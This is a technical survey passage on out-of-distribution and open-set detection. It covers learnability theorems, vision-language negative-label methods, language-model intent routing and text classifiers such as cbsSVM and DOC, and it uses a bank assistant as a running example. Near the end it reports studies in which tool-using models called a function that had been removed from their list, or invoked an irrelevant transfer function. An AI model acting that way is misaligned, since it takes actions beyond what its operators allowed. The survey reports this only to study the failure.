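The condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap and the family H is reasonably rich. Suppose H contains one classifier that makes no errors on known inputs and another that makes none on unknown inputs, such as one that rejects everything. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero for every u.

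The left-hand side is not zero. In the region where both kinds of input occur, a classifier that accepts will be wrong about the unknown inputs, and one that rejects will be wrong about the known ones. If both densities are at least 1/m on a region of volume V and every error costs 1, the risk of any classifier is at least

min(u, 1 − u) × V/m,

which is positive whenever u lies strictly between 0 and 1. The condition fails, so no algorithm can learn to reject in this setting.

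In the bank's case, accepting "I need a new card" has a risk of 0.4u and rejecting it has a risk of 0.1(1 − u). The lowest possible risk is the smaller of the two. It is zero at u = 0 and u = 1 and peaks at 0.08 when u = 0.2, so it is not a straight line.

Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn rejection for every pair of known and unknown distributions, unless all the classifiers it can choose from accept and reject the same inputs. Some of these pairs overlap, and the proof uses one in which all known and unknown inputs lie on a single point.

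Measuring performance with AUROC does not avoid the problem. Suppose known requests consist of two wordings, A and B, in equal numbers, and all unknown requests use wording A. Ranking B above A as more likely to be known gives an AUROC of 0.75. If the unknown requests all use wording B instead, the same ranking gives 0.25. The training data do not show which ranking is right.

Even when known and unknown classes do not overlap, rejection may not be learnable. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but Fang and colleagues prove that it can prevent a family from learning rejection. If the family has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and contains a classifier that accepts infinitely many inputs, then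 no algorithm can learn rejection for all pairs of non-overlapping distributions. This is because a finite VC dimension leaves some ways of dividing a finite set of points into accepted and rejected ones that no classifier in the family can produce. If known classes occupy the points to be accepted and an unknown class occupies the points to be rejected, every classifier in the family makes errors. The theorem covers standard neural networks because they have a finite VC dimension.

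### Conditions under which rejection is learnable

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, each for a restricted collection of distributions:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If known and unknown inputs never coincide, fully connected networks can learn to reject exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided the network is large enough. The result also covers thresholds on softmax confidence, its temperature-scaled version and the energy score.
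- **A short list of known distributions.** If only finitely many distributions of known inputs are possible and the inputs lie in a bounded region, rejection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one classifier comes close to the best result on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them.
- **Unknowns that fill the gaps.** Here an even mixture of known and unknown inputs must have a density between 1/b and b throughout a fixed region of finite volume. Any part of the region without known inputs must therefore contain unknown ones, at a density within fixed limits. Rejection is learnable if the family has limited flexibility and always contains a classifier with no errors.
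- **Distant unknowns.** If every unknown input lies more than a distance τ from every known one and the input space is closed and bounded, rejection is learnable. The nearest-neighbour score is one method that works.

Fang and colleagues call the question open for near unknowns, because some near-unknown tasks probably involve overlap. They add that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

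The result for finitely many inputs formally applies to text, since there are about 10^94 possible requests of at most 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. But the theorem concerns what happens as the training set grows without limit. Without further assumptions, learning could amount to memorizing the supported requests, and with so many possible requests, no bank could collect enough of them.

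### Fixed and open-ended amounts of data

Such negative results seem at odds with detectors that work reasonably well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, attribute part of the mismatch to how strict the definition of learnability is. Fang and colleagues require a single number of training examples to be enough for every pair of distributions in the collection, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still reach the required accuracy and stop, but it may need more examples for some distributions than for others.

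They also propose a general procedure that considers every pair of distributions in the collection that could have produced the training examples. It accepts an input only if none of the unknown distributions in those pairs could produce it. It therefore never accepts an unknown input, and its only possible error is rejecting known ones. A developer can estimate how often that happens from fresh known examples. For an assistant, this would mean collecting supported requests until the procedure rejects few new supported ones.

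| Assumption about the distributions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs never coincide | No | No |
| They lie more than a given distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the known region has a limited diameter |
| They never coincide, and the density of either the known or the unknown inputs varies smoothly | Yes | Only if the known region has a limited diameter |
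| They never coincide, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

Relaxing the definition therefore turns three negative results into positive ones. Two are for regions of unlimited size, with either distant unknowns or smooth densities, and the third is for convex regions with a density. Relaxing the definition does not help when the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs never coincide. In that case, every learning rule has an expected error of at least u(1 − u) on some pair of distributions. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are unknown.

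The proof uses a simple case in which all the unknown inputs are at one point of an interval and the known inputs are elsewhere on it. A classifier could easily find that point from examples of both, but any finite number of known examples alone leaves infinitely many possible positions for it. The case also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the family contains a perfect classifier, since the family here has a VC dimension of 1.

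When the distributions are at least τ apart, the procedure reduces to accepting everything within τ of a training example. Scheirer, Jain and Boult defined the space around the training data the same way in 2014, but their objective gave no way to choose the radius. Here the radius is τ, which comes from the assumption about the unknown classes.

A limited diameter makes the number of examples needed finite, but that number can still be impractically large. Suppose the known inputs fill a ball with a diameter of 4τ in 768 dimensions. Covering it takes at least 2^768 balls of radius τ, or about 10^231. The guarantee is useful only if sentence vectors occupy far fewer dimensions.

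For convex regions, a different procedure accepts every point in the smallest convex shape containing the training examples. It fails if most known inputs lie exactly on a circle, because a polygon with its corners on the circle contains no other points of the circle. Assuming that the known inputs have a probability density excludes this case.

### Uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

The learnability theorems concern all possible algorithms, while Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticize the methods that people use. Scores based on logits, such as softmax confidence and the maximum logit, measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign. This differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any known class, because a known input can be ambiguous between classes and an unknown one can look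 like a clear member of one.

Li and colleagues tested ambiguous known inputs using ImageNet photographs that human annotators judged to fit several of the dataset's labels. These photographs come from the same source as the training data, but the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other known images. The AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 0.6. In the bank's assistant, the request "my card's gone" is similarly ambiguous.

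Unknown inputs that look clear-cut were also common. Li and colleagues ran 14 image networks on three collections of unknown images. At the FPR95 threshold, the networks accepted on average 66.5% of the unknown images using softmax confidence, and more than 60% using the maximum logit, the energy score or entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For photographs of striped textures, every score did about as well as guessing. In a smaller test, a network trained only on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks.

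Their language test is weaker evidence. They used a BART language model fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so its pairs are known classes in a new style, and an assistant should accept them. Their other collection, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences and is closer to a new task. The paper's appendix reports acceptance rates of 83% to 88% for QNLI, while the main text reports more than 92%.

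Some researchers hope to solve the problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty instead. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as a model trains on more known examples, while unknown classes remain just as possible. They trained a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a distribution over its weights, to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the layer's ability to detect unknown inputs declined towards that of an ordinary network.

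### Distance from known features is not novelty

Scores based on distance in feature space fail for a different reason. A classifier learns the features that separate its known classes, and an unknown class may not differ from them in those features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the dogs' feature vectors fell almost entirely among those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

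To estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of known and unknown images, which no real detector could do. On the harder collections, the classifier still could not separate the two groups cleanly, and they call the remaining error irreducible. That claim is too strong because many detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, are not linear, and a more flexible one might separate inputs that a linear classifier cannot.

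The other source of error is features that don't help distinguish known from unknown inputs. Li and colleagues used both known and unknown images to pick the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that best separated the two. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to these directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others. For the bank, a direction that separates card orders from lost cards may be useless for detecting questions about mortgages.

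### Larger models, combined scores and sample outliers

Combining a logit score with a distance score might help if the two scores fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added the normalized Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence. The sum did better on texture images for several models but had no clear advantage on two other collections. When known and unknown inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, so combining the scores does not help tell them apart.

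Larger models did better, but progress on near unknowns was slow. Even the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 45% of the images from new ImageNet-like classes when scored by maximum logit. Among 54 pretrained networks, AUROC rose almost in proportion to accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, AUROC varied more, and it jumped for networks whose pretraining data included the unknown classes. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found is therefore weaker among strong classifiers, where pretraining data affects rejection more than small differences in accuracy do.

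In Li and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10, training on sample outliers, known as outlier exposure, helped with most new classes but not with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also cut accuracy on known classes by more than 10% when the images were altered or unfamiliar. An assistant trained this way might similarly do worse on supported requests written in slang.

An extra "other" class depends on its examples in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

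### Why likelihood does not solve the problem

A generative model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, which seems closer to the question a detector has to answer. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unknown rises with the ratio

p(x | unknown) / p(x | known),

and a generative model of the known data supplies only the denominator. Ranking inputs by the denominator alone is correct if unknown inputs are spread evenly over the space. This is the Principle of Indifference, on which Scheirer and colleagues based open space risk, applied to the unknown classes, and it depends on the choice of space in the same way.

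Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict in one dimension. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known inputs ranks all inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with its mean far below 0 fits the known data badly, but it ranks inputs from lowest to highest and reaches about 0.92, the best possible result for these two distributions. In a test on image features, a model of the known classes got steadily better at detecting unknown images as its fit was made worse.

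In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative image models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Li and colleagues cite the explanation that such models mainly capture low-level relations between neighbouring pixels and little of what an image depicts. They found the same failure in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model was trained on ImageNet, but it often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately, so it could not identify them as unfamiliar.

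An input can also have a high likelihood without being typical. In a standard normal distribution with 768 dimensions, almost every sample lies about 28 units from the centre, yet the density is far higher at the centre. An unknown input there would get a higher likelihood than practically any known one. One could test whether an input is typical, for example by its distance from the centre, but Li and colleagues point out that other measures are equally defensible. The average of the 768 coordinates is close to 0 for typical samples and exactly 0 at the centre, so a test using that average would treat the centre as typical.

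The level of detail a model captures also affects which inputs it treats as unlikely. In another example from Li and colleagues, the training data cover 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would treat any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, although both are known. Language models assign likelihoods to sentences, so they could similarly treat reports of lost cards as less likely than requests to block a card, because customers word the reports in many more ways.

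### What the impossibility results leave open

The theorems rule out algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the best classifier on every pair of distributions in a broad collection, but not methods that work well on the pairs that occur in practice. If ambiguous wordings made up 1% of supported and 1% of unsupported requests, always accepting them would cause errors on at most 1% of all requests, although the linear condition would still fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties, and perhaps because the theory is about the worst case while the methods are used on average cases.

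The experiments by Li and colleagues also support a milder conclusion than theirs, that nobody can know how well a score will work without knowing something about the unknown inputs. They call the use of ordinary classifiers for detection fundamentally flawed, but most of the scores they tested did better than guessing on most collections, and pretraining on many classes improved them.

### Guarantees from unlabeled requests

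Developers can get some of that information after an assistant has launched. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) studies a setting with labeled training data and unlabeled deployment data. The deployment data contain a new class, and the known classes may also have changed since training.

One way to detect the new class is to train a classifier to tell training data from deployment data. Inputs from the new class occur only in deployment, so with unlimited data the classifier will identify them. With limited data, it may instead learn how the known classes have changed. If customers have become angrier since the bank collected its training requests, the classifier might flag angry reports of lost cards as new.

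Their method, CoLOR, instead looks for a rule that flags at least a given share of the deployment data while flagging as little of the training data as possible. Since nobody knows how large the new class is, CoLOR trains one output for each of several candidate shares. It keeps the output that flags the most deployment data while flagging less than 1% of held-out training data. The reasoning is that if a rule flags almost no training requests but 7% of deployment requests, most of those are probably new.

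This inference requires two assumptions. Some classifier in the family must separate the new class perfectly from the known ones, and any known input that occurs in deployment must also have been possible in training, although its frequency may have changed. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that weaker conditions are not enough here, because every algorithm does no better than chance on some problem that meets them. Earlier work had shown that those conditions are sufficient when only the proportions of the known classes change.

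They also prove that CoLOR's rule can greatly outperform the obvious approach of training a classifier to separate training from deployment data. In a simplified problem with linear classifiers and more parameters than examples, the rule reaches an AUROC above 0.9 while that classifier falls below 0.5. The theorem covers only rare new classes, which must make up less than 0.2% of deployment inputs when the training and deployment sets are equally large.

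The experiments used larger shares, averaging 7% to 16%. One used Amazon product reviews, with product categories as classes. Reviews in the known categories differed in sentiment, positive or negative, between training and deployment, and an unseen category served as the new class. Chaudhari and colleagues report that CoLOR clearly outperformed existing open-set methods across their image and text data when the known classes shifted.

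### Which assumptions a stream of requests could meet

Most of these guarantees would be hard to obtain for an assistant. Nearly all the positive results assume that known and unknown inputs never overlap, but a message such as "I need a new card" or "It's not working" can be a supported request from one customer and an unsupported one from another. The classifier could separate some of these cases if it also received earlier turns of the conversation or the state of the customer's account.

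A minimum distance between known and unknown requests is plausible for questions about the weather, but much less so for "unblock my card", which differs from a supported request by two letters. The assumption would hold only if the encoder placed those two requests far apart, and the developer would still have to know the distance τ, which depends on the unknown requests.

Smooth densities fit requests poorly, because many customers type exactly the same words. If 2% of requests read "block my card", then 2% of the probability is at a single point in feature space, and no density can represent that. The assumption that unknown inputs fill all the gaps also fails, since customers ask a bank about a limited range of things. Convexity would require everything between the supported intents to be supported, but an unsupported request, such as changing a card's spending limit, could easily lie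 between "block card" and "transfer money".

CoLOR's assumptions are also demanding, but a developer can come closer to meeting one of them. Crowd workers' requests probably don't cover the slang, typing errors and complaints of real customers, so a first version might flag "yo my plastic's vanished" as a new class. Adding real supported requests to the training data would reduce this problem. Running the assistant produces the unlabeled data, and the guarantee requires no advance description of the unknown class. However, the guarantee covers only a class that has already appeared in the collected requests. If the bank's customers start asking about a new product, the developer will need a new batch of requests.

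## The case that descriptions should define what is known

The impossibility theorems apply to a system that learns only from labeled examples of the known classes. Developers usually have more information, because every class has a name and someone decided what it should cover. A bank can write down what "block card" means before it collects any requests. In the newest view of rejection, an input is known if it fits one of these names or descriptions, however far it is from the training examples, and unknown if it fits none.

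### Matching images to names

The idea became practical for images with CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Pretraining moves the vector of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To build a classifier, a developer writes a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class and encodes it. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose phrase vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Researchers call this "zero-shot" because it needs no example images of the classes.

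Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned these similarities into a rejection score called maximum concept matching (MCM). For K names with similarities s₁ to s_K, the score is

S = max exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is a temperature, set to 1 in most of their tests. This is softmax confidence with encoded names in place of trained weights.

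An image with similarities of 0.24, 0.17 and 0.16 to three names gets an MCM score of 0.350, while one with 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23 gets 0.337 despite its higher top similarity. Cosine similarities are so small compared with τ that the score depends almost entirely on how far the top one exceeds the average, as it does with ODIN's large temperatures. Ming and colleagues found that images of unknown classes tend to be about equally similar to every name, so this gap is more informative than the top similarity. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, MCM reached an average AUROC of 0.915 without any training on ImageNet.

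CLIP's pretraining data include pictures of most common objects, so "unknown" can't mean "absent from training". Ming and colleagues define the known classes by the task's list of class names. Anything else is unknown, even if the pretraining data contain thousands of pictures of it. Vaze and colleagues had to treat a network pretrained on some of the unknown classes as an exception, but with CLIP such pretraining is normal.

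### A finite list is still a closed set

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that a model with such broad pretraining still has an open-set problem, but that its source has moved from the training set to the list of names. If the right name is missing from the list, the classifier still picks the closest one.

They tested each model twice on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the first run, the model chose from all 1,000 class names, and they recorded which images it labeled correctly. In the second, they removed the correct name from the list for each image, so any label the model chose was wrong. They then checked whether the models' uncertainty scores could separate the correct labels of the first run from the errors of the second.

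Six image-text models labeled between 62% and 79% of the images correctly in the first run. With a threshold that kept 95% of these correct labels, only 46% to 58% of all accepted labels were correct. For CLIP with softmax confidence, this implies accepting about 69% of the images whose name was missing. A threshold strict enough for 95% of accepted labels to be correct kept at most 11% of the correct labels. The test is hard because removing a single name often leaves closely related names on the list.

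Miller and colleagues found that adding the names of related classes worsened both accuracy and rejection, even though a list of every noun would, in theory, leave nothing out. They also tried adding random strings of letters as decoys for unknown images. With 2,500 decoys, a model called ImageBind mislabeled 22,872 images in the second run instead of 50,000, but its accuracy in the first run fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

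### Names for the unknown

Real words make better decoys. NegLabel, a method from 2024, takes nouns and adjectives from the lexical database WordNet and keeps those least similar to the known names. Its score is

S = Σ_known exp(s/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s/τ)),

with τ = 0.01, so an image gets a low score if it matches the negative names better than the known ones.

The results depend on which words are on the negative list. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives the example of a photograph from the known class "daisy". Its similarity is 0.319 to "daisy", but 0.342 to "african daisy" and 0.348 to "blue-eyed african daisy", which were both negative names. Counting only these three names, the score is about 0.03, and the daisy is rejected as unknown. *NegRefine* therefore uses a language model to remove 307 negative names that were subcategories of a known name and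 1,749 that were proper nouns. It also adds a score for images that match both a known and a negative name, such as a bee on a flower. The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet's classes as the known ones.

| Method | Average over four collections of unknown images | Hardest collection |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 52.6% | 79.3% |
| NegLabel | 35.1% | 68.7% |
| NegRefine | 30.1% | 62.0% |

Using WordNet for the filtering would not have worked, because it lists "african daisy" beside "daisy" and not under it. Whether an African daisy is a known flower therefore depends on which definition of "daisy" the developer adopts, and more photographs would not settle that.

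Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct for such mistakes statistically. They assume that some share of the words in the list belongs to known classes, and subtract the estimated contribution of those words from the denominator. This lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet from NegLabel's 25.4% to 22.4%. The source of the words made a much larger difference. When they replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, FPR95 on a collection of nature photographs rose from 1.9% to 65.4% for NegLabel and from 1.8% to 54.9% for their own method, presumably because the common words include few names of species.

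Keeping only the least similar words also leaves near unknowns uncovered. *NegAS* (2026) has a language model propose negative names for an object detector, then discards "school bus" and "sofa" as too close to the known names. To cover near unknowns, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, give a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, a typical picture from each known class and have it propose similar classes as negative names. For far unknowns, they found that starting from known images kept the proposals too close to the known classes, so they used generated images of other things. Average FPR95 on far unknowns was 1.4%, slightly better than the 1.6% for a threshold on the highest similarity alone.

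### What replaces open space

Scheirer and colleagues defined open space as the region far from the training examples. On the newer view, it is whatever the descriptions leave out, so its extent depends on their wording rather than on the data. Distance from the training data is no longer a reason to reject an input. "Yo my plastic's vanished" may resemble no training request and still fit "report lost card", while "unblock my card" fits no intent even though it is almost identical to a supported request. The new definition has no formula like the volume ratio, so developers cannot calculate how much a list of descriptions leaves out.

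*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses this dependence on the list to create training data. It fine-tunes a language model to choose an intent from a short list of candidates or to answer "out of scope". To create out-of-scope examples, the researchers take a supported request and leave its true intent off the list. The same request can then be a known or an unknown example depending on the list, so they need no unsupported requests.

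The list of descriptions can also grow during use. The assistant in Hong, Lang and colleagues' *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) stores descriptions of a user's things, such as a blue cup or a puppy. When an object comes up in conversation, a multimodal language model decides whether it matches a stored description or needs a new entry. If the model wrongly rejects a match, the object ends up with two entries, so the assistant regularly compares its entries and merges duplicates.

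### Giving a language model the list of intents

A developer can match requests to intent names the way CLIP matches images to class names, by encoding both and comparing the vectors. The encoded names then replace the class means that OpenMax computes from training examples. A more direct method is to list the supported intents in a language model's prompt and tell the model to answer "out of scope" if none fits.

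*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* tested this on the 150 intents collected by Larson and colleagues. It compared Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the intent names, with RoBERTa, a text encoder fine-tuned on about 15,000 labeled requests, including some out-of-scope ones. Haiku rejected 85.6% of the out-of-scope test requests and RoBERTa 58.1%, but Haiku was right on only 89.2% of the supported requests, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa. The reported F1 scores imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests and RoBERTa about 10, so part of Haiku's lead on out-of-scope requests comes from rejecting more readily. Its clearer advantage is flexibility. When the researchers divided the intents between two imaginary apps, Haiku scored about 94% on each with only the list of intent names changed.

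The wording of the prompt can change the rejection rate. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), language models sorted documents into sixteen categories or rejected them. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37.2% and 64.2% of the documents that belonged to no category, depending on which of three prompts they received. The prompt with generic category definitions produced the most rejections. The researchers didn't measure how many valid documents the models rejected, so the definitions may have made the models stricter without making them more accurate.

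The breadth of the intents matters too. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) merged narrow intents into broader ones and varied the length of the list. Language models got worse at detecting out-of-scope requests with broader intents and longer lists, and their performance fell more than that of a small fine-tuned encoder. Breadth hardly changed their accuracy on supported requests, so a bank that merged "report lost card" and "block card" into "card problems" might miss the decline if it tested only supported requests.

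### Do descriptions settle the scope?

The strongest objection is that a short description does not determine what an intent covers, and a language model fills the gap with its own knowledge. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) gives an example from a dataset of banking requests. For "How do I locate my card?", one language model inferred that the card was missing and chose "lost or stolen card". The dataset's label is "card arrival", because customers who write this are usually waiting for a new card in the post. The model's reading of the name was sensible, but the bank used the name differently. A simple classifier chose the correct label by finding similar training requests, such as "Where is my card?".

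A model's general knowledge can also override the list of functions it is given. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user asked xLAM-2-8b, a model trained to call software, to buy shares after the researchers had removed the order-placing function from its list. The model called the missing function anyway, with the right arguments. The researchers audited 78 such failures, and 92.3% followed the same pattern.

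A model can also make a less obvious error by calling a listed function that can't serve the request. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants a refund when the only available function transfers money. They tested five small language models on requests that the offered function could not serve. When they paired requests and functions at random, the models called the function at most 0.16% of the time. When every detail in the request fitted one of the function's parameters, the rate was between 11% and 42%, and reached 90% for one model when there were more details to fit. Replacing one parameter with another that the request didn't mention cut the rate by 58% for one model and 83% for another. These models evidently relied more on whether the details fitted than on what the function was for. Larger models have the problem too.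 *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a function about one time in five when all the available ones were irrelevant.

Defenders of descriptions can reply that examples also leave an intent's scope open, and that a description is much easier to correct. After the error with "locate my card", the bank could add that "card arrival" includes questions about where a new card is. A description can also state what an intent excludes, which examples of known classes never do. The bank policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents, lists the permitted actions, such as freezing a card or paying a loan, and requires the agent to refuse requests related to any other user. The impossibility results show that some assumption about the unknown is necessary, and exclusions like these are assumptions that the bank's staff can read and dispute. Exclusions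 don't help when two customers type "I need a new card" and want different things.

The reply is weaker against the influence of general knowledge. Ordinary software can block a call to a function that isn't on the list, but it would let a refund request trigger a transfer, because the transfer function is on the list. Liu and colleagues adjusted the models' attention weights and cut such errors by 80%, but a bank can do this only with access to its model's internals.

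### "Can my son get a card"

If the bank uses vector similarity to compare requests with its three intent names, "can my son get a card" will probably be fairly similar to both "report lost card" and "block card". A negative name such as "order card" could catch it, but a method that keeps only the least similar words would discard that name because it is too close to "block card". A language model given the same three names should more easily recognize that the request fits none of them, because getting a card is not the same as reporting one lost, blocking one or transferring money.

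Its answer could change if the bank renamed "report lost card" as "replace or order a card", perhaps because the same staff handle both. The request would then fit a supported intent, although the customer's words, the model and the training examples had not changed. Under the policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, the request is out of scope because the policy does not list issuing cards among the permitted actions. The rule about other users is a less certain reason to refuse, since the son may not be a customer and the parent may want an extra card on their own account. The bank could remove the doubt by adding one line to the description stating whether the intent includes extra cards for family members.

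## Do bounded regions and tail models work on text classifiers?

Researchers began applying open space risk and Weibull tails to text in 2016, first to product reviews and newsgroup posts and later to requests of about ten words. Closed regions and separate limits for each class have done well in these tests. OpenMax usually beat a fixed threshold on softmax confidence but lost to simpler methods. The reasons for this well-established result are still uncertain.

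### A ball around each class

Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, wanted a region that, unlike the slab of the 1-vs-set machine, is closed on every side. Their method, cbsSVM, classifies documents by their similarity to the centre of a class:

1. Turn each document into two vectors, one that counts its words and one that counts its two-word sequences, with more weight on rare ones.
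2. Compute the centre of the class as 16 times the average vector of its documents minus 4 times the average of all other documents. The subtraction reduces the influence of words that are common everywhere.
3. Compare a document with the centre using five similarity measures on each of the two vectors. This gives ten numbers.
4. Train an SVM on those ten numbers to separate the class from all the others, and convert its score into a probability.
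5. Reject a document if no class reaches a probability of 0.5.

A document is accepted only if it is similar enough to the centre, so the accepted region is roughly a ball in the original space of word counts. Its radius is the distance from the centre to the SVM's boundary. The ball is approximate because a measure such as cosine similarity accepts a cone, which is bounded only if all document vectors have a limited length. Fei and Liu state that, ideally, each class follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution around its centre, with the same spread in every direction. They assume nothing about the unknown classes.

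They tested cbsSVM on 18,828 posts from 20 newsgroups and on Amazon reviews of 50 types of product, where the task was to identify the type. They varied the number of classes in the test from 10 to 50 and the share of known classes from 25% to 100%. cbsSVM had the highest macro-F1 in 23 of the 28 settings, including 17 of the 21 settings with unknown classes. They compared it with methods including the W-SVM and the PI-SVM, which had the advantage of being given the share of test classes that was unknown.

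With two known classes out of ten, however, cbsSVM did badly. It scored 0.450 on the Amazon reviews, against 0.603 for the W-SVM, and 0.417 on the newsgroups, against 0.666. It accepted far too many unknown documents. Fei and Liu traced this to the ball's radius, which depends on the distance to the other known classes, so nothing limits it when the only other known class is far away.

To check this, they kept one known class fixed, a newsgroup about the X Window system, and changed the other. When the other class was a newsgroup about Microsoft Windows, the classifier rejected 51% of the unknown posts, and F1 for the fixed class was 0.567. When it was a newsgroup about cars, the classifier rejected only 16%, and F1 fell to 0.367. Vignotto and Engelke found the same weakness in the Extreme Value Machine.

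### A Weibull layer on a text network

The following year, Prakhya, Venkataram and Kalita tried the simplest version of the same idea on learned vectors in *Open Set Text Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They represented each document by the average of its pretrained word vectors and measured its cosine similarity to the mean document vector. The similarities were too close together and sometimes overlapped, so they abandoned document-level cosine similarity. Averaging probably removes much of what sets a document apart, since most documents share the same common words.

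They then trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence of word vectors, and replaced its softmax with a Weibull layer based on OpenMax. An ensemble of decision rules used the activation vector to decide whether to reject an input. On ten types of Amazon product with two of them known, this model scored 0.797, compared with 0.450 for cbsSVM and 0.603 for the W-SVM. With seven known types, it scored 0.727 and cbsSVM scored 0.775. The pattern was similar on the newsgroups, where the Weibull network led cbsSVM 0.668 to 0.593 with 5 of 20 known and trailed it 0.685 to 0.720 with 15 known.

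The network's lead when few classes are known can't be credited to the Weibull layer alone. Prakhya and colleagues took the older methods' scores from earlier papers and reported no results for a softmax version of their own network. The older methods used word counts, so the network's better features could account for much of the difference.

### Separate yes-or-no outputs

*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) replaces the softmax output layer with a separate sigmoid for each class, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives the probability that a document belongs to that class. Training uses documents from the other known classes as negative examples. If such a layer gave "what's the weather" the logits from the earlier example, −4, −7 and −6, the three probabilities would be about 0.018, 0.001 and 0.002. All are far below one half, so DOC would reject the request.

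DOC then sets a separate threshold for each class from the probabilities that the class's own training documents receive. It treats these as one half of a Gaussian centred on 1, creates the other half by reflection, and calculates the standard deviation σ. The threshold is

t = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ).

If three training documents score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, then σ is 0.061 and the threshold is 0.82. If they score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, then σ is 0.29 and the threshold is at its minimum of 0.5. The threshold is therefore higher for a class that the network recognizes confidently than for a more varied class.

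Shu and colleagues compared DOC with OpenMax on the same kind of convolutional network and on Fei and Liu's data. The table gives macro-F1 for different shares of known classes.

| Method | Newsgroups, 25% known | 50% | 75% | Reviews, 25% known | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cbsSVM | 0.593 | 0.701 | 0.720 | 0.557 | 0.615 | 0.586 |
| OpenMax | 0.357 | 0.599 | 0.762 | 0.416 | 0.570 | 0.642 |
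| DOC, every threshold at 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.874 | 0.511 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
| DOC, thresholds set per class | 0.823 | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.666 |

On the newsgroups, most of DOC's lead over OpenMax came from the sigmoid outputs. The per-class thresholds helped most when most classes were unknown. With 75% of classes known, they made almost no difference, and they slightly lowered the score on the newsgroups.

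OpenMax ran with its default settings, including a tail of 20 examples. Shu and colleagues fairly criticize OpenMax because tuning it requires examples of unknown classes, but the table compares DOC with an untuned OpenMax. Another convolutional network with Weibull layers, by Prakhya and colleagues, gives an idea of how much such choices matter. On the same 20 newsgroups, it scored 0.668 with 5 known classes, compared with 0.357 for this version of OpenMax, and 0.685 with 15 known classes, compared with 0.762.

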